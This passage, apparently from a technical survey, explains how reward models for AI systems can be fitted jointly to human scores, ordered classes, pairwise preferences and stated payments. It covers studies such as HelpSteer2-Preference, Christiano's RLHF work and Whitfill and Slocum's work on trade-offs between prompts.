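The left side is how strongly the scores pull the two utilities together, and the right side is how strongly the preference pushes them apart. The push weakens as the gap grows. The two sides are equal at a gap of about 0.67, with utilities of 3.34 and 2.66, and the model then predicts that 66% of people will prefer the first answer. If the preference counts three times, as it should when three people have expressed it, the right side triples and the gap becomes about 1.29.

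| Labels | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| two scores of 3 | 0 |
| one preference | no finite value |
| two scores of 3 with noise 1, one preference | 0.67 |
| the same scores, three preferences | 1.29 |
| two scores of 3 with noise 2, one preference | 1.48 |
| two scores of 3 with noise 0.5, one preference | 0.22 |
| ten scores per answer with noise 1, averaging 3, and one preference | 0.10 |
| two labels of "acceptable", one preference | 1.13 |

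The last row uses the thresholds and logistic noise of the earlier three-class example. A shared class constrains the gap less than a shared score with unit noise does.

The labels are compatible. With unit noise, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1.41, so equal scores are quite likely when the true gap is 0.67. The ridge penalty from the section on pairwise preferences also gave a gap of about 0.7 for a single win, because the penalty has the same effect as giving every option an extra score of 0 with unit noise.

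### Joint fitting, fitting in sequence, and averaging

**Joint fitting** minimises the whole loss at once. Every label influences the model until training ends, but someone has to choose or estimate the weights.

**Fitting in sequence** trains the model on one kind of label and then continues with another. This is convenient when a trained model already exists, but nothing in the second stage keeps the model consistent with the first labels. In the example, training on the scores gives a gap of 0, and training on the preference then widens it at every step. With a step size of 0.1, the gap is about 0.67 after 8 steps and 2.9 after 100, so the result depends on when training stops.

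**Averaging** fits a separate model to each kind of label and combines the outputs. Each model can use its own software, but the outputs need a common unit first. If one model's scores run from 0 to 4 and another's from −33 to 3, their plain average will rank options almost exactly as the second model does. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation fixes this. Even after this rescaling, the average gives both models the same weight for every option, including options where one model was trained on many labels for similar options and the other on none.

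### Ratings and comparisons on one quality scale

Researchers who measure image quality have used joint fitting to merge datasets. Pérez-Ortiz, Mikhailiuk and colleagues (2019), in *From pairwise comparisons and rating to a unified quality scale*, combine Thurstone's model for comparisons with Gaussian noise for ratings, and link the two scales by a straight line. They choose the unit so that 75% of people prefer the better of two images that are one unit apart. A parameter c gives the noise in ratings as a multiple of the noise in one person's impression of an image during a comparison. (Their printed formula also multiplies the rating noise by the slope of the line, which fits this interpretation only if the slope is 1.)

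They tested the method on four of the Mechanical Turk tasks from *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, for which correct answers exist. The errors are root-mean-square errors.

| Task | c | Error, scores | Error, comparisons | Error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 0.91 | 0.258 | 0.304 | 0.189 |
| Ages from photographs | 0.76 | 0.442 | – | 0.388 |
| Pitch of piano notes | 1.74 | 0.602 | 0.316 | 0.334 |
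| Spelling mistakes | 0.81 | 0.785 | 0.953 | 0.892 |

The combined fit was the most accurate for distances and ages. For piano notes and spelling, it was slightly worse than the fit to the better format alone, although it used the labels from both. With so few items this could be chance, but it could also mean that the assumption of a straight line or of equal noise for all items is wrong.

The ages have no result for comparisons alone because the comparisons split the photographs into unconnected groups. Adding the scores connected them. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also simulated this situation with ten observers, leaving the comparisons in two unconnected groups and removing a fifth of the ratings. The combined fit had an error of 0.207, compared with 0.200 for comparisons in a fully connected design that took about the same amount of observers' time.

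Ratings do not always add much to pairwise comparisons. The combined scale correlated at 0.997 or higher with the scale from comparisons alone in a set of compressed videos and in TID2013, a collection of more than 3,000 distorted images. The TID2013 ratings covered only 175 images.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues suggest using ratings if a pilot gives c below 1, and comparisons if it is above 1. That threshold is too low when both kinds of label take the same time. A comparison involves the noise of two impressions, so by the large-sample calculation in the previous section, the break-even value of c for close options is about 1.25. Comparisons can still be the better choice below that value if they are faster. In TID2013, c was 1.24, but a comparison took 3.4 seconds and a rating 7.7, so by the same calculation comparisons give less than half the squared error for the same time.

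The method can also join datasets from different laboratories. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues merged TID2013 with LIVE, a collection of 779 rated images, by gathering 1,158 comparisons within LIVE and 946 between the two collections. They used the comparisons within LIVE to convert its ratings to the common unit, and those between the collections to place the two relative to each other. In *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics* (2020), Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later realigned existing data into one set of more than 4,000 images.

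One straight line may not fit a whole dataset. *The relation between MOS and pairwise comparisons* finds a strong linear relationship between mean opinion scores (MOS, the average ratings) and comparison-based scales, but the relationship differs between scenes. Comparing images of different scenes improved the agreement. Where that is impractical, the joint loss can give each scene its own α and β.

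Comparisons can also be used only to break ties. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment* (2026), people first rate each stimulus on a four-level scale, then compare only the pairs that the ratings left ambiguous. The method turns the ratings into preferences, replaces ties with the direct comparisons where they exist, and fits Thurstone's model to the result. This uses comparisons where they are most informative but, like any conversion of scores to pairs, discards the size of the rating differences.

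### Feedback as noisy choice

Some feedback is neither a score, a class nor a preference between two displayed options. Jeon and colleagues, whose account treats each kind of feedback as a noisy choice, combine any number of them in one likelihood:

$$P(\text{all feedback}\mid u)=\prod_i\frac{e^{\lambda_i u(c_i)}}{\sum_{c\in C_i}e^{\lambda_i u(c)}}.$$

Here Cᵢ is the set of options the person had, cᵢ is the one they chose, and u(c) is the utility of the robot behaviour that option c represents. The coefficient λᵢ is the reciprocal of the noise. With two options, λᵢ is 1/κ and the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. Giving each kind of feedback its own λ serves the same purpose as the noise levels in the joint loss.

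Numerical scores do not fit this formula directly. Metz and colleagues list ratings among the choices, but they map every rating of a behaviour to that behaviour, so all ratings would be equally probable and a rating would carry no information about the utility. One can still describe a Gaussian score as a noisy choice by assuming that the rater tries to be accurate. If the payoff of reporting s is −(s − β − αu)²/(2v²), a noisy choice of s has exactly the Gaussian distribution used in the joint loss.

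Jeon and colleagues model approval as a preference for the actual behaviour over the expected one, citing evidence that people reward and punish relative to what they expected. If the same applies to a thumbs-up for a chatbot, the threshold for giving one depends on the user's expectations, and treating it as fixed means misinterpreting some of the labels.

The product also assumes that the pieces of feedback are independent once the utility is known. This is reasonable when researchers decide which question to ask, but it fails when people choose how to respond. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it onto a better path reveals more than someone who had only the off switch. Jeon and colleagues therefore model the choice of feedback type as another noisy choice.

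The framework can also help decide what to ask next, by finding the kind of feedback expected to give the most information, adjusted for cost if necessary. In simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations were best at first, when the estimate of the reward was still rough, and comparisons were better later for refining it.

### HelpSteer2-Preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct comparison of scores and preferences for reward models. For each of about 10,000 prompts, annotators rated two chatbot answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then reported which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie.

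Three to five people judged most pairs. To get each preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgements of the pair and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these three judgements differed widely and the 22% whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement, measured with more weight on larger disagreements, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but part of that rise is automatic because the procedure removes disagreement. The procedure also removes many close pairs, which are useful evidence about distances.

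The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores, but the annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. This is the conflict from the worked example. Unlike in Bansal and colleagues' study, the same people gave both kinds of label while seeing both answers, so the coarse scale probably explains much of the conflict.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in several ways. The figures are average accuracies on RewardBench.

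| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry with margins | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley–Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then Bradley–Terry with margins | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
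| Scaled Bradley–Terry, then helpfulness regression | 92.2 |

These differences are small. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, so the 0.7-point gap between regression alone and the best sequence is about 21 pairs, and the 0.3-point gap between regression and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch is about 9. A score of 93% on this many pairs has a standard error of about half a point. For each method, the researchers also tried three learning rates, tested up to four saved versions of each model, and reported the best RewardBench result. Selecting models on the test itself raises all the figures and makes their order less reliable.

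Forty-two training prompts shared a run of seven words with prompts in RewardBench, often just a common opening phrase. Without the overlapping prompts, the best sequence's score fell to 93.3. The researchers did not rerun the regression baseline without those prompts, so it is unclear how much of the 0.7-point gain would remain.

Another experiment suggests that the benefit came from the new preference judgements rather than from the change of loss. When the second stage used pairs derived from the helpfulness scores, the result was 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. Direct preferences also did better than derived ones when the researchers trained a chatbot with direct preference optimisation. The chatbot scored 40.4 with direct preferences and 32.6 with derived ones on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model compares answers.

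The order of the stages also mattered. Regression did badly as a second stage, and the researchers suspect this was because training began with very large errors, since the Bradley–Terry model's outputs ran from about −35 to 5 while the ratings ran from 0 to 4. Adding an offset and a slope, as in the joint loss, would avoid this.

Only the regression models produced calibrated scores. Their outputs typically stayed between 0 and 4, where 3 means mostly helpful and 4 perfectly helpful. Wang and colleagues infer calibration from this range and do not report how closely the predictions matched new ratings. Their best model extrapolated the best sequence, moving the weights about one and a half times as far from the regression model as the second stage had. It scored 94.1 on RewardBench, but its outputs there ranged from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer scored −15 was as likely to be the better of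 its pair as the worse. The second stage had improved the ordering slightly, but the scores no longer corresponded to the rating scale. The regression model is therefore the better choice for a developer who wants to discard all answers below "mostly helpful".

Later work has trained on both kinds of label together. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, give one language model two outputs. They train one on about 80,000 preference pairs and the other on the HelpSteer2 ratings. The two outputs share the network's internal representation of an answer but can imply different utilities, so this combines the labels more loosely than the joint loss above.

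Zhang and colleagues used these reward models to train a small chatbot and to select the best of up to 405 answers, on prompts unlike those in the training data. A larger reward model assessed the results in place of human judges. Joint training did best in both tests, and using the preference output alone worked about as well as averaging the two outputs. Averaging two separately trained models helped when training the chatbot, but it was worse than using the preference model alone when selecting answers, because the ratings model was weaker.

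Their theorem offers less support than the experiments. It guarantees that an answer's average predicted rating is at least a constant times its preference score, minus another constant. A higher preference score therefore raises the guaranteed minimum, but the rating itself can still fall. If the second constant is large, the guarantee is weak.

### Six simulated kinds of feedback

Metz and colleagues tested a wider range of feedback, all of it simulated from a known reward. They used ten environments: six in which a simulated body learns to move, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. The six kinds of feedback were:

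- ratings from 1 to 10 of short stretches of behaviour;
- comparisons of two stretches;
- demonstrations by an expert program;
- corrections, in which the expert improves on a given stretch;
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a cluster of similar situations and actions;
- comparisons of two such clusters.

The reward models for ratings and descriptions used a squared-error loss, and the others used a Bradley–Terry loss. Demonstrations became preferences for the expert's behaviour over random behaviour, and corrections became preferences for the improved version. A separate program then learned to act from each reward model.

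Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally led to the best performance, although demonstrations worked best in the swimming task. This ranking is not a direct guide to data collection, because the simulation computes the average reward of a cluster exactly, which a person would find hard to do. The main experiments also assumed error-free feedback. When the researchers added noise, the models trained on descriptions were the most robust.

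Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the outputs of the six reward models, either equally or with less weight on uncertain outputs. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged body learns to run, the average matched the best single kind of feedback. In Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind. Even the HalfCheetah result is modest, since the average drew on about six times as many labels as each single model. In earlier HalfCheetah trials, the researchers normalised the outputs before averaging, and every pair of feedback types that excluded corrections did better than either type alone. Including corrections, the weakest type, lowered the results.

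The study also found only a weak link between a reward model's correlation with the true reward and the final performance of the program trained on it. In Ant, a four-legged walking task, the correlation was high but the trained program did poorly. In Humanoid, some reward models had a low correlation but still produced nearly expert behaviour. One likely reason is that the correlation is measured on a fixed dataset, which may not contain the behaviour the program reaches during training. A reward model can also misjudge most mediocre behaviour and still guide a program well if it ranks good behaviour at the top. Measuring the correlation therefore doesn't replace testing the trained program's behaviour.

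### Checking a combined model

Zhao recommends judging comparison-trained reward models by their pairwise accuracy on new pairs, their calibration and the behaviour they lead to. A model trained on several kinds of label needs a check for each kind.

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of new pairs in which the model gives the preferred option the higher utility. Perfect accuracy is usually impossible because human judgements vary. When people compare C and D, even a model with the true utilities would match only 62% of votes, and two randomly chosen people agree 53% of the time. A fair test therefore compares the model's accuracy with the highest accuracy that the variation in repeated human judgements allows.

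**Squared error** on new scores has a minimum too. If the score noise is 1, even a perfect model has a mean squared error of 1. An error well below that on the training scores is a sign of overfitting.

**Calibration** needs a separate test for each kind of prediction. When the model gives one option in a pair an 80% chance of being preferred, people should prefer it about 80% of the time. Answers with a predicted score of 3 should receive new scores that average 3, and the predicted frequency of each class should match its observed frequency. Pairwise accuracy does not detect these errors. Suppose a model's utilities are all twice the true ones. It orders every pair correctly, but it predicts that 95% of people will prefer E to D when only 82% do. The error shows up in the average logistic loss on that pair, which rises from 0.48 to 0.60. Fitting one scale factor on held-out pairs corrects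 it.

**A kind of label not used in fitting** can test whether one utility underlies the different judgements. An analyst can fit the model to scores and test it on preferences, or fit it to both and test it on classes, using a few labelled options to set the thresholds. The helpfulness regression of Wang and colleagues passed a test of this kind, scoring 93.0 on RewardBench without being trained on stated preferences. A failure is harder to interpret, because it may mean that the model is poor or that people attend to different things when they score and when they compare.

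The source of the test labels also matters. Wang and colleagues' best model came within about 2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, another reward model, on pairs labelled by people, but was 11 to 19 points behind on pairs labelled by GPT-4. The Skywork model's training data apparently included GPT-4's judgements, so part of its lead may reflect agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

**Training and test pairs should not share any options.** If the training data contain "D over C" and "E over D", a model can infer "E over C" without learning anything that applies to a new option. With 100 options and all 4,950 pairs, a random split of the pairs leaves practically every test option in the training data. Splitting the options first prevents this. Eighty training options form 3,160 pairs, twenty test options form 190, and the analyst discards the 1,600 pairs that mix the two groups.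 In a combined fit, the scores and classes of the test options must also stay out of training. For chatbots, it is better to split by prompt because answers to the same prompt resemble each other. This test applies only to models that work from attributes or text. If every option has its own free utility, the model cannot predict the utility of a new option, and holding out pairs is the best test available.

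Most failures of a combined fit leave a recognisable pattern in these checks.

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| The scores have too much weight | Adding preferences barely improves pairwise accuracy, and options with equal scores stay almost tied |
| The preferences have too much weight | Pairwise accuracy is good, but predicted scores drift off the rating scale |
| The model memorises the scores | Training error is far below the score noise, and error on new scores is far above it |
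| The rating scale has uneven steps | Scores and comparisons disagree about distances mainly at one end of the scale |
| People judge differently in the two formats | Separate models each predict their own format better than the joint model does |
| Groups of options have no link | Refitting from a different starting point changes the gap between groups but not the order within them |
| Derived pairs count as new labels | The standard errors shrink, but the error on new labels does not |
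| Averaged models have different units | The combined ranking is almost identical to that of one model |
| Options appear in both training and test pairs | Accuracy falls sharply when the analyst splits by option or prompt |

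## Learning human preferences for AI systems

### How comparisons became the usual label

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between pairs of video clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds to choose. They could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, and the researchers dropped those pairs. The reward model scored each moment of behaviour, summed the scores over each clip, and used the Bradley–Terry formula to predict choices from the difference between the two totals. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

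The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently. Arbital's *Optimizing with comparisons*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, explains why scoring is difficult. A rating of a single output depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done, and a rater often has no absolute sense of either. It is also hard to give ratings that reflect slight improvements and stay consistent over many judgements, and training needs both. According to the essay, comparisons should help most early in training, when all the outputs are poor.

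Christiano and colleagues allowed for careless answers by assuming that 10% of choices were random. The model then never gives either option more than a 95% chance of being chosen, which limits the damage from one mistaken choice on an obvious pair.

The researchers also checked whether a reward model learns less from comparisons than from scores. A program that knew the true reward supplied either error-free comparisons or the exact total reward for each clip, and the researchers fitted the totals by squared error. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that they were hard to fit by regression. On the Atari games, neither label was consistently better. Exact totals contain more information than comparisons, so this result reflects how easily a network can fit each label, not the effect of human error.

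Comparisons were still a slow way to get information from people. Each one takes three to five seconds and gives at most one bit, which limits the rate to between 720 and 1,200 bits an hour. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) called comparisons inefficient for this reason and added demonstrations.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their early experiments, people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number, and comparisons were almost as useful as numbers in tests on synthetic tasks. Reading was now a large part of the work, so each person picked the best of four texts instead of two, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more answers. The loss was the logarithm of the noisy-choice formula with four options.

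Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to pairwise comparisons in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only imitated such references. The researchers also used a seven-point scale to evaluate the finished models, and the results show one of the problems with scores. Their best model's summaries got the top score 45% of the time, and the scale could not have distinguished those summaries from better ones.

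To speed up data collection for InstructGPT, OpenAI had people rank four to nine answers at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Four ranked answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36, although pairs from one ranking are not independent judgements. *SLiC-HF* (2023) treats the choice of comparisons over ratings as settled, and says only that comparing two summaries is more reliable than rating one.

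### Labels in recent work

Pairwise preferences are still the most common label in published research. The 2025 survey by Yu and colleagues sorts rewards learned from external feedback into those based on demonstrations, goals and preferences, with no category for scores. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes fitting a reward model to preferences and then optimising against it as a widely adopted approach. Exceptions include HelpSteer3, which uses graded comparisons, and WildReward, which uses ordered classes. Published research may not match what the largest AI companies do internally.

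Much of the 2026 work adds rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. *CDRRM* (2026) motivates this by arguing that a reward model trained only on pairs is opaque, which makes reward hacking more likely. A judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted share of criteria met. For example, a rubric for a programming question might give 3 points for code that runs, 2 for handling empty input and 1 for a clear explanation. An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 5/6, and one that meets the first and third scores 4/6. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that we can derive a preference from two such scores, but cannot tell from a preference which criteria each answer met.

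Several rubric methods learn from pairwise preferences. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a model that scores one answer at a time, using only pairwise preferences after a short warm-up. Yes-or-no verdicts produce many ties, so it scores each criterion as the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". *C2* (2026) also starts from binary preferences and generates both helpful and misleading rubrics for them. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it reached 87.8% on RM-Bench, 6.5 points more than a reward model that reasoned without rubrics. However, a reward model's accuracy fell when it used rubrics it had generated without this training.

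So a reward model's output can be of a different kind from the labels that people or AI judges give. The model may produce what looks like an absolute score even though nobody gave one.

### What training needs from the utilities

Let u(x, y) be the utility of answer y to prompt x. If we only compare answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to the utilities of all answers to that prompt doesn't change how well the model fits. For example, if two answers to a medical question have utilities of 1 and 3, then 11 and 13 would fit equally well.

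This freedom makes no difference when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. It also doesn't change how chatbots rank by average reward, as long as the mix of prompts is fixed. Adding 10 to the utility of every answer to the medical question raises every chatbot's average by the same amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that two utility functions rank all chatbots identically by average utility exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant that may vary by prompt. The multiple has to be the same for every prompt, so the utilities need a common unit.

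The constants do matter when a developer filters by quality, for example by discarding every answer below some utility before training on the rest. With utilities of 11 and 13, both medical answers might pass when neither should. Developers usually fix one zero for the whole model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the outputs so that the reference summaries averaged 0, and OpenAI did the same with human demonstrations for InstructGPT. This single shift cannot correct the zeros of individual prompts. A neural network places those zeros relative to one another because it uses the same parameters for all prompts, but comparisons within prompts do not test whether the placement is right.

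Distances matter as soon as training involves a compromise. The usual reward is

$$u(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where π is the chatbot's probability of giving the answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty for changing. The ideal result multiplies each answer's original probability by e^{u/β} and rescales. If two answers start out equally likely, a gap of 1.5 with β = 1 makes the better one 82% likely. Doubling the gap makes it 95% likely, although the order is the same.

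Training also involves compromises between prompts, because a change to the network that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out examples while training a chatbot with direct preference optimisation, which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

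### Trade-offs between prompts

Whitfill and Slocum's main argument concerns trade-offs between prompts. Suppose chatbot 1 avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, which is worth 100 units, while chatbot 2 has slightly better spelling and style on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Chatbot 2 wins two of the three comparisons, but chatbot 1 is far better overall.

They prove that no method using only binary comparisons within prompts can always find the most preferred chatbot. In their proof, two chatbots differ on two prompts, and each is better on one. Two developers agree about which answer is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their comparisons are identical, so any method must choose the same chatbot for both developers, and that choice is wrong for one of them. Collecting more comparisons of this kind does not help, because the developers would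 agree on those too.

Their remedy is to train on the stated payments described earlier, which put a medical correction and a spelling correction in the same unit. If w is the payment for moving from answer y to answer y′, the fit minimises

$$\sum_i\big(u(x_i,y_i')-u(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2.$$

A payment is still a judgement about a pair of answers, so annotators do not need an absolute scale for single answers. A chatbot can also be trained directly on the payments, as in direct preference optimisation, but with squared error instead of the logistic loss.

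The most relevant of their three experiments used pairs of artificial chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could compare the chatbots as wholes. Training on payments favoured the annotator's preferred chatbot in 90% of 401 cases, and training on plain preferences did so in 83%. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. In 12 of these the annotator was indifferent, so either choice counted as correct. In the other 36, training on payments gave the right choice 32 times and training on preferences 4 times. This is good evidence, but the researchers had piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded the one that looked promising.

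In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the annotators. Training on its exact utility differences gave a 50% higher average reward than training on only their signs. This is close to the worst case for preferences, because a perfectly consistent annotator's choices reveal only the order of the options.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter chatbot on the real payments.

| Measure | Trained on preferences | Trained on payments |
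|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payments shifted accuracy from style to substance, which fits the theory. But both chatbots were hardly better than chance at favouring the preferred answer, and the results depended heavily on β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the payment-weighted figures were 47.2% and 75.6%, and with β at 0.25 they were 22.8% and 28.2%. The advantage on Arena-Hard, a test that compares chatbots' answers with GPT-4's, is large as a ratio but only about two percentage points. On three tests with objective answers, the two chatbots were within half a point of each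 other.

### Objections to the argument for payments

The theorem assumes that every comparison correctly identifies the better answer. If people's choices are noisy and follow Bradley–Terry with the same noise on every prompt, enough comparisons do determine the trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum reply that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which cannot show how large the majority would be. This is true of a pair taken alone, but a reward model learns from many similar pairs at once. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss approaches the true utilities, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that utility varies smoothly with the network's representation of an answer, so no pair has to be judged twice.

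The weak point of Bradley–Terry is its noise assumption, since votes can be nearly unanimous whether the stakes are small or large. With 99% majorities on all three prompts, it credits chatbot 1 with 4.6 units and chatbot 2 with 9.2, so even unlimited data would lead to the wrong choice. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) also reports that Luce's choice axiom, from which Bradley–Terry follows, fails in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different chatbots. The same paper sets up a test for the summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected. The test multiplies each utility gap by a factor that depends on how the sources are related, such as two samples from one model or a human summary against a model's. If that factor varies, equal majorities do not mean equal utility gaps.

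The theorem also depends on what people compare. The two imaginary developers would have given different answers if they had been asked which of two corrections matters more, or which of two chatbots they prefer as a whole. Whitfill and Slocum used binary choices between whole chatbots as the correct answers in their first experiment. Such choices are impractical for real chatbots, which differ on countless prompts, but choices between two corrections would be feasible. They would show which correction is worth more but, unlike payments, not how much each is worth.

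Payments have biases too. The annotators spent no money, and Whitfill and Slocum rely on a 2005 meta-analysis for the view that hypothetical payments are close to real ones. If everyone overstated every payment by half, the ranking of chatbots would stay the same, but uneven exaggeration could change it, for instance if people named large sums for medical errors because that seemed responsible. An annotator who doesn't have the illness in question may also misjudge what a correct answer is worth to someone who does. One simple check is whether the payment for moving from answer A to answer C equals the sum of the payments for A to B and B to C, as the fitted model requires.

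The lower error on held-out payments does little to resolve these doubts. If annotators exaggerate in the same way in the training and test data, a model can lower its error by learning the exaggeration. The choices between whole chatbots are a better test because they are a different kind of label.

### Classification and comparisons across prompts

Sun and colleagues start from the opposite case, where a reward model only has to pick the best of several answers and so needs only their order. They propose a classifier that treats each comparison as two training examples, a win and a loss. Any classification method works, including decision trees, whereas Bradley–Terry needs a model that scores both answers and subtracts one score from the other.

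The classifier estimates the chance that an answer beats a typical opponent. If each of the five answers A to E is compared with the other four equally often, these chances are 12%, 31%, 53%, 64% and 91%, which is the right order. But if D is compared only with E, and C only with A and B, D wins 18% of its comparisons and C wins 81%, so the classifier wrongly ranks C above D. Bradley–Terry avoids this mistake because it takes the opponent into account. The classifier therefore relies on random pairing, or on enough similar answers for differences between opponents to average out.

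Sun and colleagues compared classifiers with Bradley–Terry models in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with noise added, and also scored the answer that each trained model picked as the best of 500. The classifiers did better overall and lost less accuracy as the labels got noisier, but Bradley–Terry was better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human annotators usually disagree more often than that, which favours the classifiers for this use.

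Later work shows why the conclusion does not carry over to reinforcement learning. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, the order is right on every prompt, but the resulting chatbot is still the wrong one. Kim and Choi cite a further problem that Razin and colleagues found in 2025. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be hard to train against. If it gives nearly the same reward to all the answers a chatbot currently produces, the chatbot gets almost no signal about how to change.

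Sun and colleagues also propose comparing answers to different prompts. Two answers from one chatbot to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators often pick the worse one. Suppose utilities within a prompt are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. About 67% of the labels are then correct. If the average utility also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, comparing answers to randomly chosen prompts raises this to about 73%, because the differences in utility are larger.

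More correct labels are not necessarily more useful, because votes on close options give the most information about distance, and part of each gap now comes from the prompts. In the simulations, though, comparisons across prompts did train better reward models, especially when the two answers to a prompt were similar in quality. The advantage largely disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten answers with the worst, so a developer could get much of the same benefit by using more varied answers to each prompt.

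These results may not hold for people. The simulated annotator subtracted one score from another, while a person would have to read two prompts and decide whether, say, a poem is better than a piece of tax advice. The annotator's scores may also not be comparable across prompts. If developers trained it on comparisons within prompts, as is usual, the labels contained no direct information about how one prompt's answers compare with another's.

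If people can make such judgements, the judgements would fix the free constant for each prompt, which would help with filtering, and could also reveal something about trade-offs. Suppose annotators rank both versions of the misspelled text between the dangerous medical answer and the correct one. Correcting the medical answer then raises utility more than correcting the spelling. This works only if annotators judge all answers on one scale of importance. An annotator who judges each answer relative to its own question might rate a perfectly spelled joke as highly as correct medical advice.

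### Annotators who disagree

A reward model is normally trained on the pooled labels of many people, so what it learns depends on who they are. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, the researchers who wrote the labelling instructions agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, but agreed with the hired annotators only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training annotators to share the researchers' standards and monitoring them throughout. Their annotators agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly above the 73% agreement among the researchers themselves. The stated goal was to produce summaries that the researchers judged to be good, so the annotators' role was to apply the researchers' standard rather than to represent the public.

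When annotators report their own preferences, a majority for one answer can arise because individuals hesitate between the two answers or because different people reliably want different ones. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model from the second case, where each annotator's choice is fixed and the randomness comes from which annotator gets the question. The fitted utility gap then equals the average gap across people if their individual deviations follow a logistic distribution. This condition fails when a small group has very strong preferences.

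Suppose eight people slightly prefer an answer laid out as a table, by 1 unit each. Two others use screen readers and prefer plain text by 8 units each. Suppose also that these units are comparable between people.

| Pooled labels | Result |
|---|---|
| Preferences, everyone consistent | table wins 80% of votes, a fitted gap of 1.4 |
| Preferences, each person noisy as in Bradley–Terry | table wins 58% of votes, a fitted gap of 0.3 |
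| Scores without limits | plain text ahead by 0.8 on average |
| Scores from 1 to 5 | tie |

Noisy votes partly reflect the minority's stronger feelings, because the eight people in the majority are almost indifferent and often vote for plain text. But the two in the minority can never contribute more than 20% of the votes, however much they care. With scores, their preference counts in proportion to its strength, up to the limit of the scale. On a five-point scale the largest possible difference is 4 points, so the two can at most cancel out eight differences of 1 point.

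Anyone who uses the ends of the scale can gain that influence, whether out of strong feeling, habit or strategy. Dividing each person's scores by their own standard deviation, as Whitfill and Slocum do with payments, limits it. After the division, a screen-reader user who cares much more about layout than about other things would still have a large score difference here, but one who cares strongly about everything would lose the extra weight. Whitfill and Slocum treat the utility as the developer's own and leave aside how to combine different people's preferences.

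Pooled preferences therefore suit a developer who wants every annotator to have an equal say on each pair. If the developer wants strength of preference to count and trusts people to report it honestly, pooled scores or payments are a better fit. The difference grows across many prompts, because under majority voting a minority that is narrowly outvoted each time loses on every prompt, including the few that matter most to it.

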